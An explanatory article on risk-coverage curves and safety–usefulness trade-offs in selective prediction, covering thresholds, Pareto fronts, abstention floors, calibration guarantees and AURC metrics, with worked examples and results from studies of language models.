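# Risk-Coverage Curves and Safety–Usefulness Pareto Fronts: How an AI System's Operating Point Is Chosen

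## What are risk, coverage and an operating point?

A risk-coverage curve plots an AI system's error rate (its risk) against the share of cases it handles without a person (its coverage). Many systems can be adjusted between acting on every case and acting on none. A bank, for example, can let software read clear cheques and send smudged ones to a clerk, and it can choose how smudged a cheque must be before the clerk gets it. Engineers have studied such systems since the 1950s, under names such as classification with a reject option, selective classification and selective prediction. When there are several kinds of harm and benefit to weigh, the curve's counterpart is a Pareto front, which is roughly the set of settings where improving one measure would worsen another. The operating point is the setting in actual use, with its risk and coverage, so choosing it means deciding how much the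 system does alone.

### Acting above a threshold

Suppose a system gives each case an answer and a confidence score, a number that ranks cases from safest to riskiest to act on. The operator sets a threshold. The system acts alone on cases that score at or above the threshold and defers the rest, passing them to a person. When no person is available to take over, declining to act is called abstention.

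In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a confidence between 0 and 1 next to its answer. Answers with confidence above the cutoff stand, and people review the rest. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, where an expert can still take up a rejected answer as a lower-confidence candidate.

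The curve depends only on the order of the scores. If a model halved every confidence it reported and the operator also halved the threshold, the system would act on the same cases. Ranking is therefore different from calibration, which requires, for example, that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Luo and colleagues point out that neither guarantees the other. A well-calibrated model can still rank some wrong answers above right ones, and a model can rank every right answer above every wrong one even if its confidences are badly calibrated.

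For the definitions, let g(X) be 1 if the system acts on case X and 0 if it defers. Let ℓ be the loss on that case, in the simplest setting 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let E stand for the average over the whole population of cases. Then:

- Coverage, the share of cases on which the system acts alone: u = E[g(X)]
- Selective risk, the average loss among the cases it acts on: R = E[ℓ · g(X)] / u
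- Joint risk, the errors it makes when acting alone as a share of all cases: J = E[ℓ · g(X)] = R × u

The first two definitions follow *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), which also lets g take values between 0 and 1, so that a system may act on a case with some probability. On a finite list of cases, the formulas reduce to counting, as *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) spells out. If the system acts on m of n cases, coverage is m/n, selective risk is the number of errors among those m cases divided by m, and joint risk is the same number divided by n.

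The two risks can differ greatly for the same system. A system that acts on 2% of cases and gets half of them wrong has a joint risk of only 1%. An organisation adding up total damage may accept that, but a person affected by one of the system's decisions would care about the 50% error rate.

### A curve from ten cases

Suppose ten cases are ranked by confidence, with rank 1 the most confident, and a check of every answer finds errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10. Each time the operator lowers the threshold by one rank, the system handles one more case.

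| Cases acted on | Newest case | Coverage | Selective risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

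The risk-coverage curve plots the table's selective risk values against coverage. Selective risk can fall as coverage rises. Between 40% and 70% coverage, it drops from 25% to 14.3% because the additional answers are all correct, so the single error makes up a smaller share of the total. Joint risk never falls as coverage rises, since answering a new case can add an error but cannot remove one.

Suppose a manager will accept a selective risk of up to 15%. Lowering the threshold step by step and stopping just before the risk first exceeds that limit gives 30% coverage. Because of the dips, 70% coverage also meets the limit, even though the risk is too high everywhere from 40% to 60%.

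With ten cases, much of this is luck. If the true chance of error rises steadily down the ranking, a large enough sample gives a curve that barely dips, because each new batch of cases is at least as error-prone as the average of those before it. A dip that persists in a large sample suggests that the score has put some cases in the wrong order.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways to choose a row of the table. The operator can set a penalty for each deferral and minimise the sum of errors and penalties, cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. In the ten-case list, a penalty of 0.3 errors per deferral leads to 70% coverage, where one error and three deferrals add up to 1.9. A 15% cap on selective risk or a 50% minimum coverage leads to the same row. Other values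 can lead to other rows. For example, a penalty of 0.2 gives 30% coverage.

Franc and colleagues proved that the three problems have solutions of the same form, provided the expected loss on each case is known. The system should act when that loss is below some threshold and defer when it is above. Exactly at the threshold, it may have to act with a fixed probability to meet the target. The approaches differ in what the operator has to specify. Assigning a loss to a deferral is hard, as Franc and colleagues note, when errors and deferrals are measured in different units, such as injuries and staff hours.

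### Coverage as a measure of autonomy

Coverage is a natural first measure of autonomy because it measures how often the system acts with no person involved. It is also easy to calculate. C. K. Chow of IBM noted in a 1970 paper, reprinted in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977), that operators can simply count the rejections, whereas finding the errors usually takes human inspection.

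Coverage counts every case equally, so it doesn't reflect the stakes, whether mistakes can be reversed, or how long the task is. Regulators do consider the stakes. According to *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, a paper on medical AI, the few machine-learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had by then approved for use without human supervision were all in low-risk settings. A system that releases 5% of bank transfers unchecked may be able to do more lasting damage than one that files 90% of incoming emails into folders, even though its coverage is much lower. A case might be a single reply or a day of unsupervised software work, and each counts once.

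The loss can account for part of this. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, gave different mistakes different weights because reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. An asterisk in a sum of money is easier to notice. Such weights make risk reflect the stakes but leave coverage unchanged. Coverage could also be weighted, by hours of unsupervised work or money moved, and the algebra would still hold because a weighted average is still an average, but someone would have to justify the weights.

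### Dominance and the Pareto front

When a system is judged on two or more scores, its settings no longer have a single order from best to worst. Here are four invented settings of one system, scored on harm (harmful outcomes per 1,000 tasks) and usefulness (tasks completed per 100).

| Setting | Harm | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 45 |
| C | 5 | 40 |
| D | 6 | 80 |

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C because it has less harm and more usefulness, so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to pick C. No setting dominates A, B or D, so those three make up the Pareto front. Choosing among them means trading harm against usefulness.

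The operator has another option, which is to randomise. Before each task, a weighted coin selects setting 1 with probability w and setting 2 otherwise. If the settings have harms h₁ and h₂ and usefulness s₁ and s₂, the averages over many tasks are

harm = w·h₁ + (1 − w)·h₂, usefulness = w·s₁ + (1 − w)·s₂.

As w runs from 0 to 1, these two numbers trace the straight line between the two settings. An even mixture of A and D has harm 3.5 and usefulness 55, which beats B on both scores. Although no single setting dominates B, it leaves the front once mixtures are allowed, and the new front is the whole line from A to D.

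In an example from Chow's 1970 paper, two classes of pattern overlap on a stretch where every pattern is equally ambiguous. A threshold alone must either accept the whole stretch, which gives an error rate of 1/8 and no rejections, or reject the whole stretch, which gives no errors and a rejection rate of 3/8. The only way to reach the points between these two is to accept ambiguous patterns at random with some fixed probability. Varying that probability gives every point on the line between them.

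Selective risk is a ratio, so it can't simply be averaged across settings the way coverage and joint risk can. An even mix of the 30% and 70% settings from the ten-case list has 50% coverage and 5% joint risk, which puts it on the straight line between the two settings. Its selective risk is 5/50, or 10%, whereas averaging the two settings' selective risks of 0% and 14.3% would give 7.1%. The ordinary threshold has a selective risk of 20% at the same coverage, twice that of the mix.

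Mixing can treat two identical cases differently because of a coin toss. The averages don't show this, and it may be hard to justify to the person who lost the toss.

### Calibration sets and p-values

Every quantity so far is an average over a population that nobody can observe in full. Developers estimate these quantities from a calibration set, which is a set of labelled cases that were not used in training and are used to choose or test a threshold. (The name has little to do with calibrated confidence.) The estimates are only useful if the calibration cases resemble the cases the system will later handle. The usual formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration cases with future cases would not change any of the probabilities.

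Two numbers set how strict the test is. The risk limit α is the highest risk the developer will accept, say 5%. The failure probability δ is the accepted chance, say 10%, that the procedure wrongly passes a threshold whose true risk is above α. This chance arises because the calibration set is a random sample. If many teams ran the same procedure on fresh calibration sets, no more than one in ten would pass such a threshold in the long run.

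Jürgens and colleagues warn against skipping δ and picking the threshold at which the calibration error rate is 5%, because this ignores the variation between finite samples. A threshold with a true risk of 6% will often have an error rate of 5% or less on a couple of hundred cases, and the developer will discover the higher risk only after deployment.

The p-value measures how easily luck could explain a good result. It is the highest probability of a calibration result at least as good as the one observed, assuming the true risk at the threshold is α or worse. At 30% coverage, the system accepts three cases from the ten-case list and makes no errors. A system with a true error rate of 5% would get three cases in a row right with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, so the p-value is 0.86 and the result is almost no evidence that the risk is below 5%. With 45 accepted cases and no errors, the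 p-value is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 0.099, and the threshold just passes at δ = 10%.

The 0.099 is the probability of getting a record this clean if the threshold were just bad enough to fail, not the probability that the threshold is bad. The calculation also assumes that the developer fixed one threshold before looking at the calibration data. Someone who tries fifty thresholds and keeps the best has fifty chances to get a good result by luck. A certificate is a statement that the true risk is at most α, produced by a procedure that errs with probability at most δ. To be valid, it has to account for the search over thresholds.

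### From cheque readers to the risk-coverage plane

The reject option began with Chow's work in 1957 at Burroughs, a maker of business machines, on reading numerals printed in magnetic ink. Bad printing and electrical noise corrupted the signal from each character. In Chow's design, the machine calculates the probability of each possible character given the signal, and rejects the character if the highest probability is below a set threshold. Chow proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors.

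Chow's 1970 paper moved from single settings to the whole trade-off between errors and rejections. Rejected patterns went to a rescan or manual inspection. Chow counted errors as a share of all patterns, including rejected ones, so his error rate is joint risk in current terms. The paper also shows how the rejection threshold depends on costs. If an error costs Wₑ, a rejection Wᵣ and a correct reading W꜀, the machine should reject a pattern whenever the chance of error exceeds (Wᵣ − W꜀)/(Wₑ − W꜀). With costs of 10, 1 and 0, the threshold is a 10% chance of error.

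Chow's rules assume that the designer knows the probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what can be guaranteed when learning from a finite training sample, and they named the risk-coverage trade-off. They plot risk against coverage and call a point achievable if some learning algorithm reaches at least that coverage, at no more than that risk, with probability at least 1 − δ. The best trade-off is the boundary between achievable and unachievable points. It runs from ordinary learning, which has full coverage, to what they call perfect learning, in which the system never errs on the cases it accepts.

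El-Yaniv and Wiener show that a learner can achieve perfect learning, meaning it makes no errors on the cases it acts on, in a noise-free world where one of the candidate rules is right about every case. The learner keeps every rule that fits the training data and acts only where all of those rules agree, without using a threshold on a confidence score. The true rule is among them, so a unanimous answer must be correct. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of cases rejected shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the size of the training sample. If there are infinitely many, the share may not shrink. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of cases on which any learner that insists on zero errors has to reject everything.

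## What gives a risk-coverage curve its shape?

The shape of a risk-coverage curve depends on the system's overall error rate, μ, and on how well its confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. At 100% coverage, the selective risk equals μ. For a given μ, the ranking determines the rest of the curve.

### Perfect, random and real rankings

If a score ranked every right answer ahead of every wrong one, the system could act on a share 1 − μ of cases without error, and every case after that would be an error. At a coverage c above 1 − μ, the selective risk would be (c − (1 − μ))/c. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure real systems against this curve. Selecting cases by a score with no information is the same as selecting them at random, so the selective risk is μ at every coverage and the curve is flat.

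The ten-case list, with its three errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10, lies between the two:

| Coverage | Perfect ranking | Ten-case list | Random ranking (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| 70% | 0% | 14.3% | 30% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% | 30% |
| 90% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

At 90% coverage the list does as well as a perfect ranking, because the one case it leaves out is an error.

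A real curve can also rise above the flat line. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested six language models on two sets of scientific questions. The language model broke each question into conditions, and a separate model checked every condition against the evidence. The confidence score was set by the clearest verdict, for or against, on any single critical condition. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, withholding the least confident answers lowered the error rate. Mistral Large's fell from 59.5% at full coverage to 50.6% at 80%. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, all six models had a higher error rate at 80% coverage than at 100%. FLAN-T5's rose from 44% to 46.3%, which means the least confident fifth of its answers had an error rate of only about 35%, lower than that of the answers it kept. The score may be the cause, since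 one clear verdict makes it high even when the other conditions are in doubt. The six results are not independent, though, because all six models relied on the same checker.

Even the best possible score may not reach the perfect-ranking curve. Suppose all the cases look alike and 30% of the answers turn out wrong for reasons nobody could have predicted. Every score then gives the flat curve, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the score is bad.

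Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap between the real and the perfect curve by a sum of five terms. These account for outcomes that the input doesn't determine, a model too weak to learn what the input does determine, cases ranked in the wrong order, sampling error, and a remainder for imperfect training and changed conditions. In their experiments on image classifiers, noisier labels and weaker models both widened the gap, as did moving a cancer-detection model to images from a different hospital system. The terms are hard to separate in practice because, as Rabanser and Papernot note, a more capable model often ranks its answers better too.

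### Marginal and average error

Let e(u) be the error rate of the cases at position u in the ranking, where u runs from 0 for the most confident case to 1 for the least. This is the marginal error rate, the error rate of the next cases the system would take on if the operator lowered the threshold slightly. Adding it up from the top of the ranking gives the joint risk, and dividing by coverage gives the selective risk:

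J(c) = ∫₀ᶜ e(u) du, R(c) = J(c)/c.

The slope of the curve follows from the rule for differentiating a ratio:

R′(c) = (c·e(c) − J(c))/c² = (e(c) − R(c))/c.

So the curve rises where the newly added cases are worse than the average of those before them, and falls where they are better. This is why the ten-case list's curve dips after 40% coverage. Dividing by c makes the left side of the curve jumpier. An error in fourth place raises the list's selective risk by 25 percentage points, but one in tenth place raises it by less than 8.

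For example, if the marginal error rate is e(u) = 0.3u², then J(c) = 0.1c³ and the average error rate is R(c) = 0.1c².

| Coverage | Marginal error rate | Selective risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 70.7% | 15% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

At 50% coverage, the system is wrong on 2.5% of the cases it handles, but its marginal error rate, the rate among cases right at the cutoff, is 7.5%. For this curve, the marginal rate is always three times the average. If the marginal rate grew in proportion to uᵏ, the ratio would be k + 1, so a ranking that concentrates its errors more tightly at the end has a larger ratio.

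Suppose a manager sets a limit of 5% on selective risk. The system can go up to 70.7% coverage, where the last cases it accepts have a 15% error rate. The slope formula implies that when any curve is rising as it crosses the limit, the marginal error rate at that point is above the limit.

This happens because the low error rates of the safest cases offset the higher error rates of riskier ones. Out of every 100 cases, the first 41 or so each have an error rate of 5% or less and together produce about 0.7 errors. The next 30 all have error rates above 5% and together produce about 2.9 errors. The 71 cases therefore produce about 3.5 errors, which meets the 5% limit, even though the second group's own error rate is nearly 10%. If the manager had applied the limit to each case's error rate, coverage would have stopped at 41%, with a selective risk of 1.7%.

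The choice between the two limits depends on who bears the errors. A company that pays for all the mistakes may care only about the total. A patient whose scan is among the last ones accepted gets no benefit from the easy scans accepted earlier. Chow's cost rule limits the marginal rate, because it rejects a case when that case's own chance of error exceeds a ratio of costs.

### The abstention floor

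Systems with the same error rate can have very different coverage, depending on how well they rank their cases. For example, three systems that each get 10% of all cases wrong could face the same 5% limit on selective risk. The one with a random ranking can't act at all, the smooth example reaches 70.7% coverage, and a perfect ranking reaches 94.7%, which is the maximum possible. A perfect ranking also gives the maximum coverage for any other system whose overall error rate is above the limit.

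The argument takes three steps. Let p be the coverage and α the risk limit. The cases the system acts on contribute at most αp to the overall error rate, since their average error is at most α. The cases it leaves contribute at most 1 − p, which would mean that every one of them was an error. Therefore

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The right-hand side is the abstention floor, the smallest share of cases the system must leave to someone else. For the ten-case list with a 15% limit, it is 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%. The system can therefore handle at most eight of the ten cases, and with its actual ranking it can handle seven.

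The floor is calculated for a fixed set of answers, so a system that revises its answers has a new μ and a new floor. The calculation also assumes that μ describes the cases the system will meet, that the true selective risk, not just the measured risk, is within the limit, and that no case can have a loss above 1. It requires no assumption about how the score works.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, computed floors for language models at a risk limit of 10%. When picking out the names of people, places and organisations in the CoNLL-2003 texts, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.24 and a floor of 15.6%, while one with 3 billion had an average loss of 0.42 and a floor of 35.6%. The floors also varied widely between tasks. Averaged over five models, the loss on the open-ended questions of NQ Open was 0.80, which gives a floor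 of 78.2%. Extracting data into a fixed format had a floor of zero because its average loss, 0.03, was already below the limit.

Abstaining on more cases than the floor requires doesn't guarantee that the system meets its risk target. Kotte splits the minimum abstention rate for a given score into the floor plus two gaps. The first, the ordering gap, could shrink with a better score. The second, the dispersion gap, arises when losses come in degrees, as in the name-finding task, where an answer can be partly right. If every text had a loss of 0.24, no selection of texts would average 0.10, so the system would have to abstain on everything despite a floor of 15.6%. When the largest possible loss is a known value M below 1, the floor rises to (μ − α)/(M − α), because each case left out can remove less of the total loss.

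### Measured curves for language models

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, measured several points on the curve for a group of three language models. The models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system records the leading answer's share of the vote and its lead over the next answer. It then uses calibration questions where the debate stood at a similar point to calculate a cautious lower estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The system acts once this estimate is high enough, and a person reviews the question if it never is.

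The operator sets the strictness by choosing a budget, which is a limit on joint risk (wrong actions as a share of all cases). The first three rows below show the results for three budgets on MMLU-Pro, a set of 8,312 exam questions with up to ten options each. The last column is calculated from the other figures by subtraction.

| Coverage | Accuracy when acting | Joint risk | Error rate of the newly added cases |
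|---|---|---|---|
| 32.8% | 97.9% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 54.9% | 96.3% | 2.1% | about 6% |
| 65.6% | 95.1% | 3.2% | 10–11% |
| 100% | 84.3% | 15.7% | about 36% |

Accuracy falls by less than three points while coverage doubles, but the cases added in the third row have about five times the error rate of those in the first. The last column is approximate because a larger budget also lets the system act in an earlier round, when its answer may be different. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, has a steeper curve. Raising coverage from 53.7% to 75% lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 83%, and the added questions had an error rate of about 27%.

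The elaborate stopping rule did little to improve the curve. When Wang and colleagues tuned an ordinary confidence threshold to the same 71.1% coverage on MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 93.9% for their rule. The rule's benefit is that it converts a stated budget into an operating point without a search for a threshold on each task.

On two of the harder sets, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (multistep reasoning problems), the system automated nothing at any budget up to 30%. After the final round, the debating models were wrong on 28% of GPQA questions and 34% of MuSR questions. They may still answer some of these questions reliably, but a cautious estimate needs data, and the sets have only 546 and 756 questions, half of which went to calibration and training. When Wang and colleagues cut the calibration data for MMLU-Pro to a quarter, from 5,319 questions to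 1,329, coverage at a 15% budget fell from 26.8% to 0.1%. On ARC-Challenge, which has easier science questions, the system also acted on nothing at a 15% budget, even though answering every question would have produced errors on only 4.5% of them. A system may therefore handle many more cases safely than the calibration data can confirm.

### Changing the score or the model

Since only the order of the scores matters, rescaling them can't improve the curve. Luo and colleagues tried rescaling the scores of a model trained only to give correct answers, using MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. At its highest level of confidence, the model was right 66.6% of the time both before and after rescaling.

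Changing the confidence score can change the curve a great deal without any retraining. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two scores, the average likelihood a model assigns to the words of its answer and the same model's verification of that answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, self-verification raised coverage at a 10% error rate from 0.9% to 46.3%. The benefit depends heavily on the task. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, self-verification lowered the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a score based on the summed likelihood lowered it to 37.5%.

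Developers can also train the model to produce a better ranking. Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three ways on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. One reward was for correctness alone, one added a penalty for badly calibrated confidence, and the third came from the area under the risk-coverage curve. The third rewards right answers and punishes wrong ones more heavily the higher they rank in confidence. Accuracy on questions like those in training was as follows:

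| Training reward | At 10% coverage | At 25% coverage | At 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 45.5% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Correctness and calibration | 53.5% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Ranking | 66.0% | 63.2% | 57.2% |

The curve after correctness training is nearly flat. On a comparison set, that model's average confidence was 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong, so a confidence threshold could barely separate right answers from wrong ones. With the ranking reward, the averages were 0.89 and 0.52. Calibration training gave the best-calibrated confidences of the three but not the best curve. The three models had similar error rates at full coverage, so the ranking reward mainly changed the curve's shape by lowering the error rate at partial coverage.

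Selective answering helped much less on unfamiliar material. All three models got between 57% and 59% of the MedQA questions right, and Luo and colleagues set a target accuracy of 75%. The model trained with the ranking reward met the target at 3% coverage, or about 38 of 1,273 test questions. The model trained with the calibration reward answered 1.4% of the questions and missed the target.

Another approach is to train the model to say when it doesn't know. This produces a single point instead of a curve, because the decision to abstain is now inside the model and there is no threshold to move. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, worked out how much of the benefit comes from better abstaining and how much from better answers. If the original model has error rate μ, the selective risk after training is

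R = μ/c − G − D·(1 − c)/c.

Here G is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of cases acted on. D is the share of withheld cases that the original model got wrong. In the ten-case list at 70% coverage, no answers change, so G is 0. Two of the three withheld cases are errors, so D is 2/3. The formula gives 0.3/0.7 − (2/3)(0.3/0.7), or 14.3%, as before. If training corrected the error at rank 4, G would be 1/7 and the risk would drop to zero.

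Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a training method that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the original model's own likelihoods and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers disagree in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with G averaging about 5 percentage points. TruthRL also offered little control over coverage. Retraining with three different rewards for abstaining moved coverage by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

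Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest training for accuracy alone and leaving abstention to a threshold. This lowered selective risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the same kind of threshold on the untrained model at equal coverage, by 3.6 points on average. Luo and colleagues found a flat curve after correctness training, but their main results rely on a different score, the confidence the model states. Zhang and colleagues also saw accuracy training weaken the model's own confidence signals in many cases, most of all for Llama. Their most dependable score came from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right, which they refitted after training. Accuracy training seems to lower the right-hand end of the curve while sometimes damaging the ranking, and refitting the score can repair much of the damage. It is unknown whether the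 effects are as large in the biggest models.

### Plateaus from coarse confidence

A threshold accepts or rejects tied cases together, as with Chow's equally ambiguous patterns, so a ranking with many ties offers few operating points. Suppose the system in the smooth example reported only two levels of confidence, one for the top half of the ranking and one for the bottom half. The only coverages above zero would be 50% and 100%, so a 5% limit on selective risk would give 50% coverage instead of 70.7%. Accepting cases from the bottom half at random would raise coverage to 60% but no further, because that half has an error rate of 17.5% and the scores no longer separate its better cases from its worse ones. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning because it creates such ties: this calibration method replaces whole ranges of scores with a single value.

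Language models that state their confidence in words or round numbers tend to create such ties. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, used confidence to decide when a model could stop reasoning early, and plotted target accuracy against actual accuracy. With stated confidence, the plot had flat steps where different targets gave the same accuracy. They got a smoother line and finer control when they used a probe's output as the score, on a model trained to widen the difference in confidence between promising and unpromising stages of its reasoning.

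Semantic entropy can have the same problem. If the sampled answers all agree for many questions, those questions tie for the lowest entropy. That may explain why, in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), no threshold on semantic entropy could bring coverage down to the level needed for a comparison with other methods. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, a model using semantic entropy to decide when to abstain still answered most questions after the experimenters replaced the passage with one that didn't support any answer.

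## What does the area under the curve measure, and what does it hide?

Researchers who compare many systems or confidence scores usually summarize each risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. This lets them rank systems without picking thresholds, but the area averages over settings that an operator may never use.

### An average over every coverage

AURC is the average selective risk over all coverages from 0 to 1:

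AURC = ∫₀¹ R(c) dc.

Franc and colleagues describe the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the expected quality of a system whose target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. A coverage of 3% therefore counts as much as one of 93%. For a finite list, the usual estimate is the mean of the selective risks after each case. The ten-case list, with errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10, has an AURC of 0.153. The smooth example, where R(c) = 0.1c², has an AURC of 0.1/3, or 0.033.

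AURC is also a weighted error rate, as Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues showed in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2025). Let G be a case's confidence percentile, the share of all cases whose confidence is no higher than its own. The system starts acting on the case when coverage reaches 1 − G and keeps acting on it at every higher coverage. At coverage c, selective risk is the joint risk divided by c, so an error on this case counts 1/c times. Averaging over all coverages gives its weight:

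∫ dc/c from 1 − G to 1 = −ln(1 − G), so AURC = E[−ln(1 − G) · ℓ].

The weights average 1, so AURC is the overall error rate with some errors counted more and others less. An error counts for more than average if it falls in the most confident 37% (1/e) of cases, and the weight grows without limit towards the top of the ranking.

In a sample of n cases, the weight of an error becomes Hₙ − Hₙ₋ᵣ, where r is the case's rank counted from the least confident and Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With ten cases, an error weighs 2.93 on the most confident case and 0.1 on the least confident. The three errors in the ten-case list weigh 1.10, 0.34 and 0.10, and their sum divided by ten is again 0.153. Luo and colleagues write the area in the same harmonic form and derive their ranking reward from it.

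### Estimating the area from a sample

Zhou and colleagues proved that the weights estimated from a sample are biased in general. They are too high for cases low in the ranking and too low for cases near the top. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, and the estimated area converges to the true one at a rate of √(ln n / n), slightly slower than the 1/√n rate of an ordinary average.

Their formula gives the mean squared error in a single weight as the sum of 1/k² for k from n + 1 − r to n. For the least confident case, that is 1/n², which soon becomes negligible as n grows. For the most confident case, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which rises toward 1.64. With ten cases, the top weight of 2.93 has a typical error of about 1.2. More data makes the top case a smaller part of the total but doesn't reduce the error in its weight.

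Zhou and colleagues took a full test set as the population, split it into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared each batch's area with that of the full set. They used three image datasets and one of Amazon reviews. The batch estimates approached the full-set value as the batches grew. They also tested SELE, a simpler formula that replaces the harmonic weight with r/n, which Franc and colleagues had proposed as an approximation to AURC that is easier to train on. Its estimates were too low and didn't reliably approach the full-set value as the batches grew.

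Franc and colleagues had also claimed that twice SELE is never below AURC. Zhou and colleagues found a counterexample with five cases, where only the most confident answer is wrong. That error has a weight of 2.28 in AURC but only 2 in twice SELE. But the inaccuracy mattered little for training. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier (ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 images), adding either SELE or the estimated AURC to the training objective lowered its AURC from 0.050 to 0.045.

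The left end of the curve causes practical problems too. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) warns that part of the curve may be missing near zero coverage because too few cases remain to calculate a risk. Tied confidence scores also need a rule for ordering or averaging. If the two most confident cases are tied and one is wrong, the selective risk after one case is either 0% or 100%, depending on which comes first in the file. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a comparison of confidence scores for image classification, uses the expected value under a random order, which is 50% here.

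### Subtracting the base error rate

A system can have a low AURC because it is rarely wrong or because its score ranks its errors well. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) points out that raw areas therefore depend on the dataset and the model. Even a perfect ranking has an area of μ + (1 − μ)·ln(1 − μ), where μ is the overall error rate. This area is 0.005 when the system is wrong on 10% of cases and 0.050 when it is wrong on 30%.

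The excess AURC, which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced in 2018, subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking. It still depends partly on the error rate, although they meant it to isolate the quality of the ranking. An uninformative score has an AURC equal to the error rate μ, so its excess AURC is 0.095 at a 10% error rate and 0.250 at a 30% error rate, although both rankings are equally useless.

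The normalised AURC fixes this by also dividing by the distance between a random and a perfect ranking:

normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking) / (AURC of a random ranking − AURC of a perfect ranking).

The normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For the ten-case list, the perfect and random areas are 0.065 and 0.300, so the normalised value is 0.38.

Jürgens and colleagues use this normalised version to compare uncertainty scores for identifying molecules, whatever the accuracy of the underlying model. When the task is to name the exact molecule, a score based on uncertainty about the ranking of candidate molecules has a normalised AURC of 0.347. A score based on uncertainty about the molecule's predicted chemical features has a value above 0.9, barely better than random.

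But an operator also needs to know the error rate, which normalising removes. The model of Jürgens and colleagues ranks the right molecule first for 13% of spectra and includes it in its top 20 candidates for 48%, yet the normalised areas for the two tasks are almost the same (0.347 and 0.359). If the operator accepts a selective risk of 50%, the abstention floor limits coverage to 26% for exact naming and 95% for the top-20 list, even with a perfect ranking. When Jürgens and colleagues chose thresholds with a statistical guarantee for the same risk limit, they could keep up to 87% of spectra in the top-20 task but only a small subset for exact naming.

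### The area under the joint-risk curve

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC itself. Selective risk, they argue, suits a system whose threshold is already fixed, because it describes only the cases that got through. Averaging it over thresholds gives too much weight to a few confident errors. They propose averaging joint risk instead, which they call generalised risk, and name the result AUGRC:

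AUGRC = ∫₀¹ J(c) dc = E[G · ℓ].

The derivation is the same as before but without the division by c, so an error's weight is its confidence percentile, which never exceeds 1.

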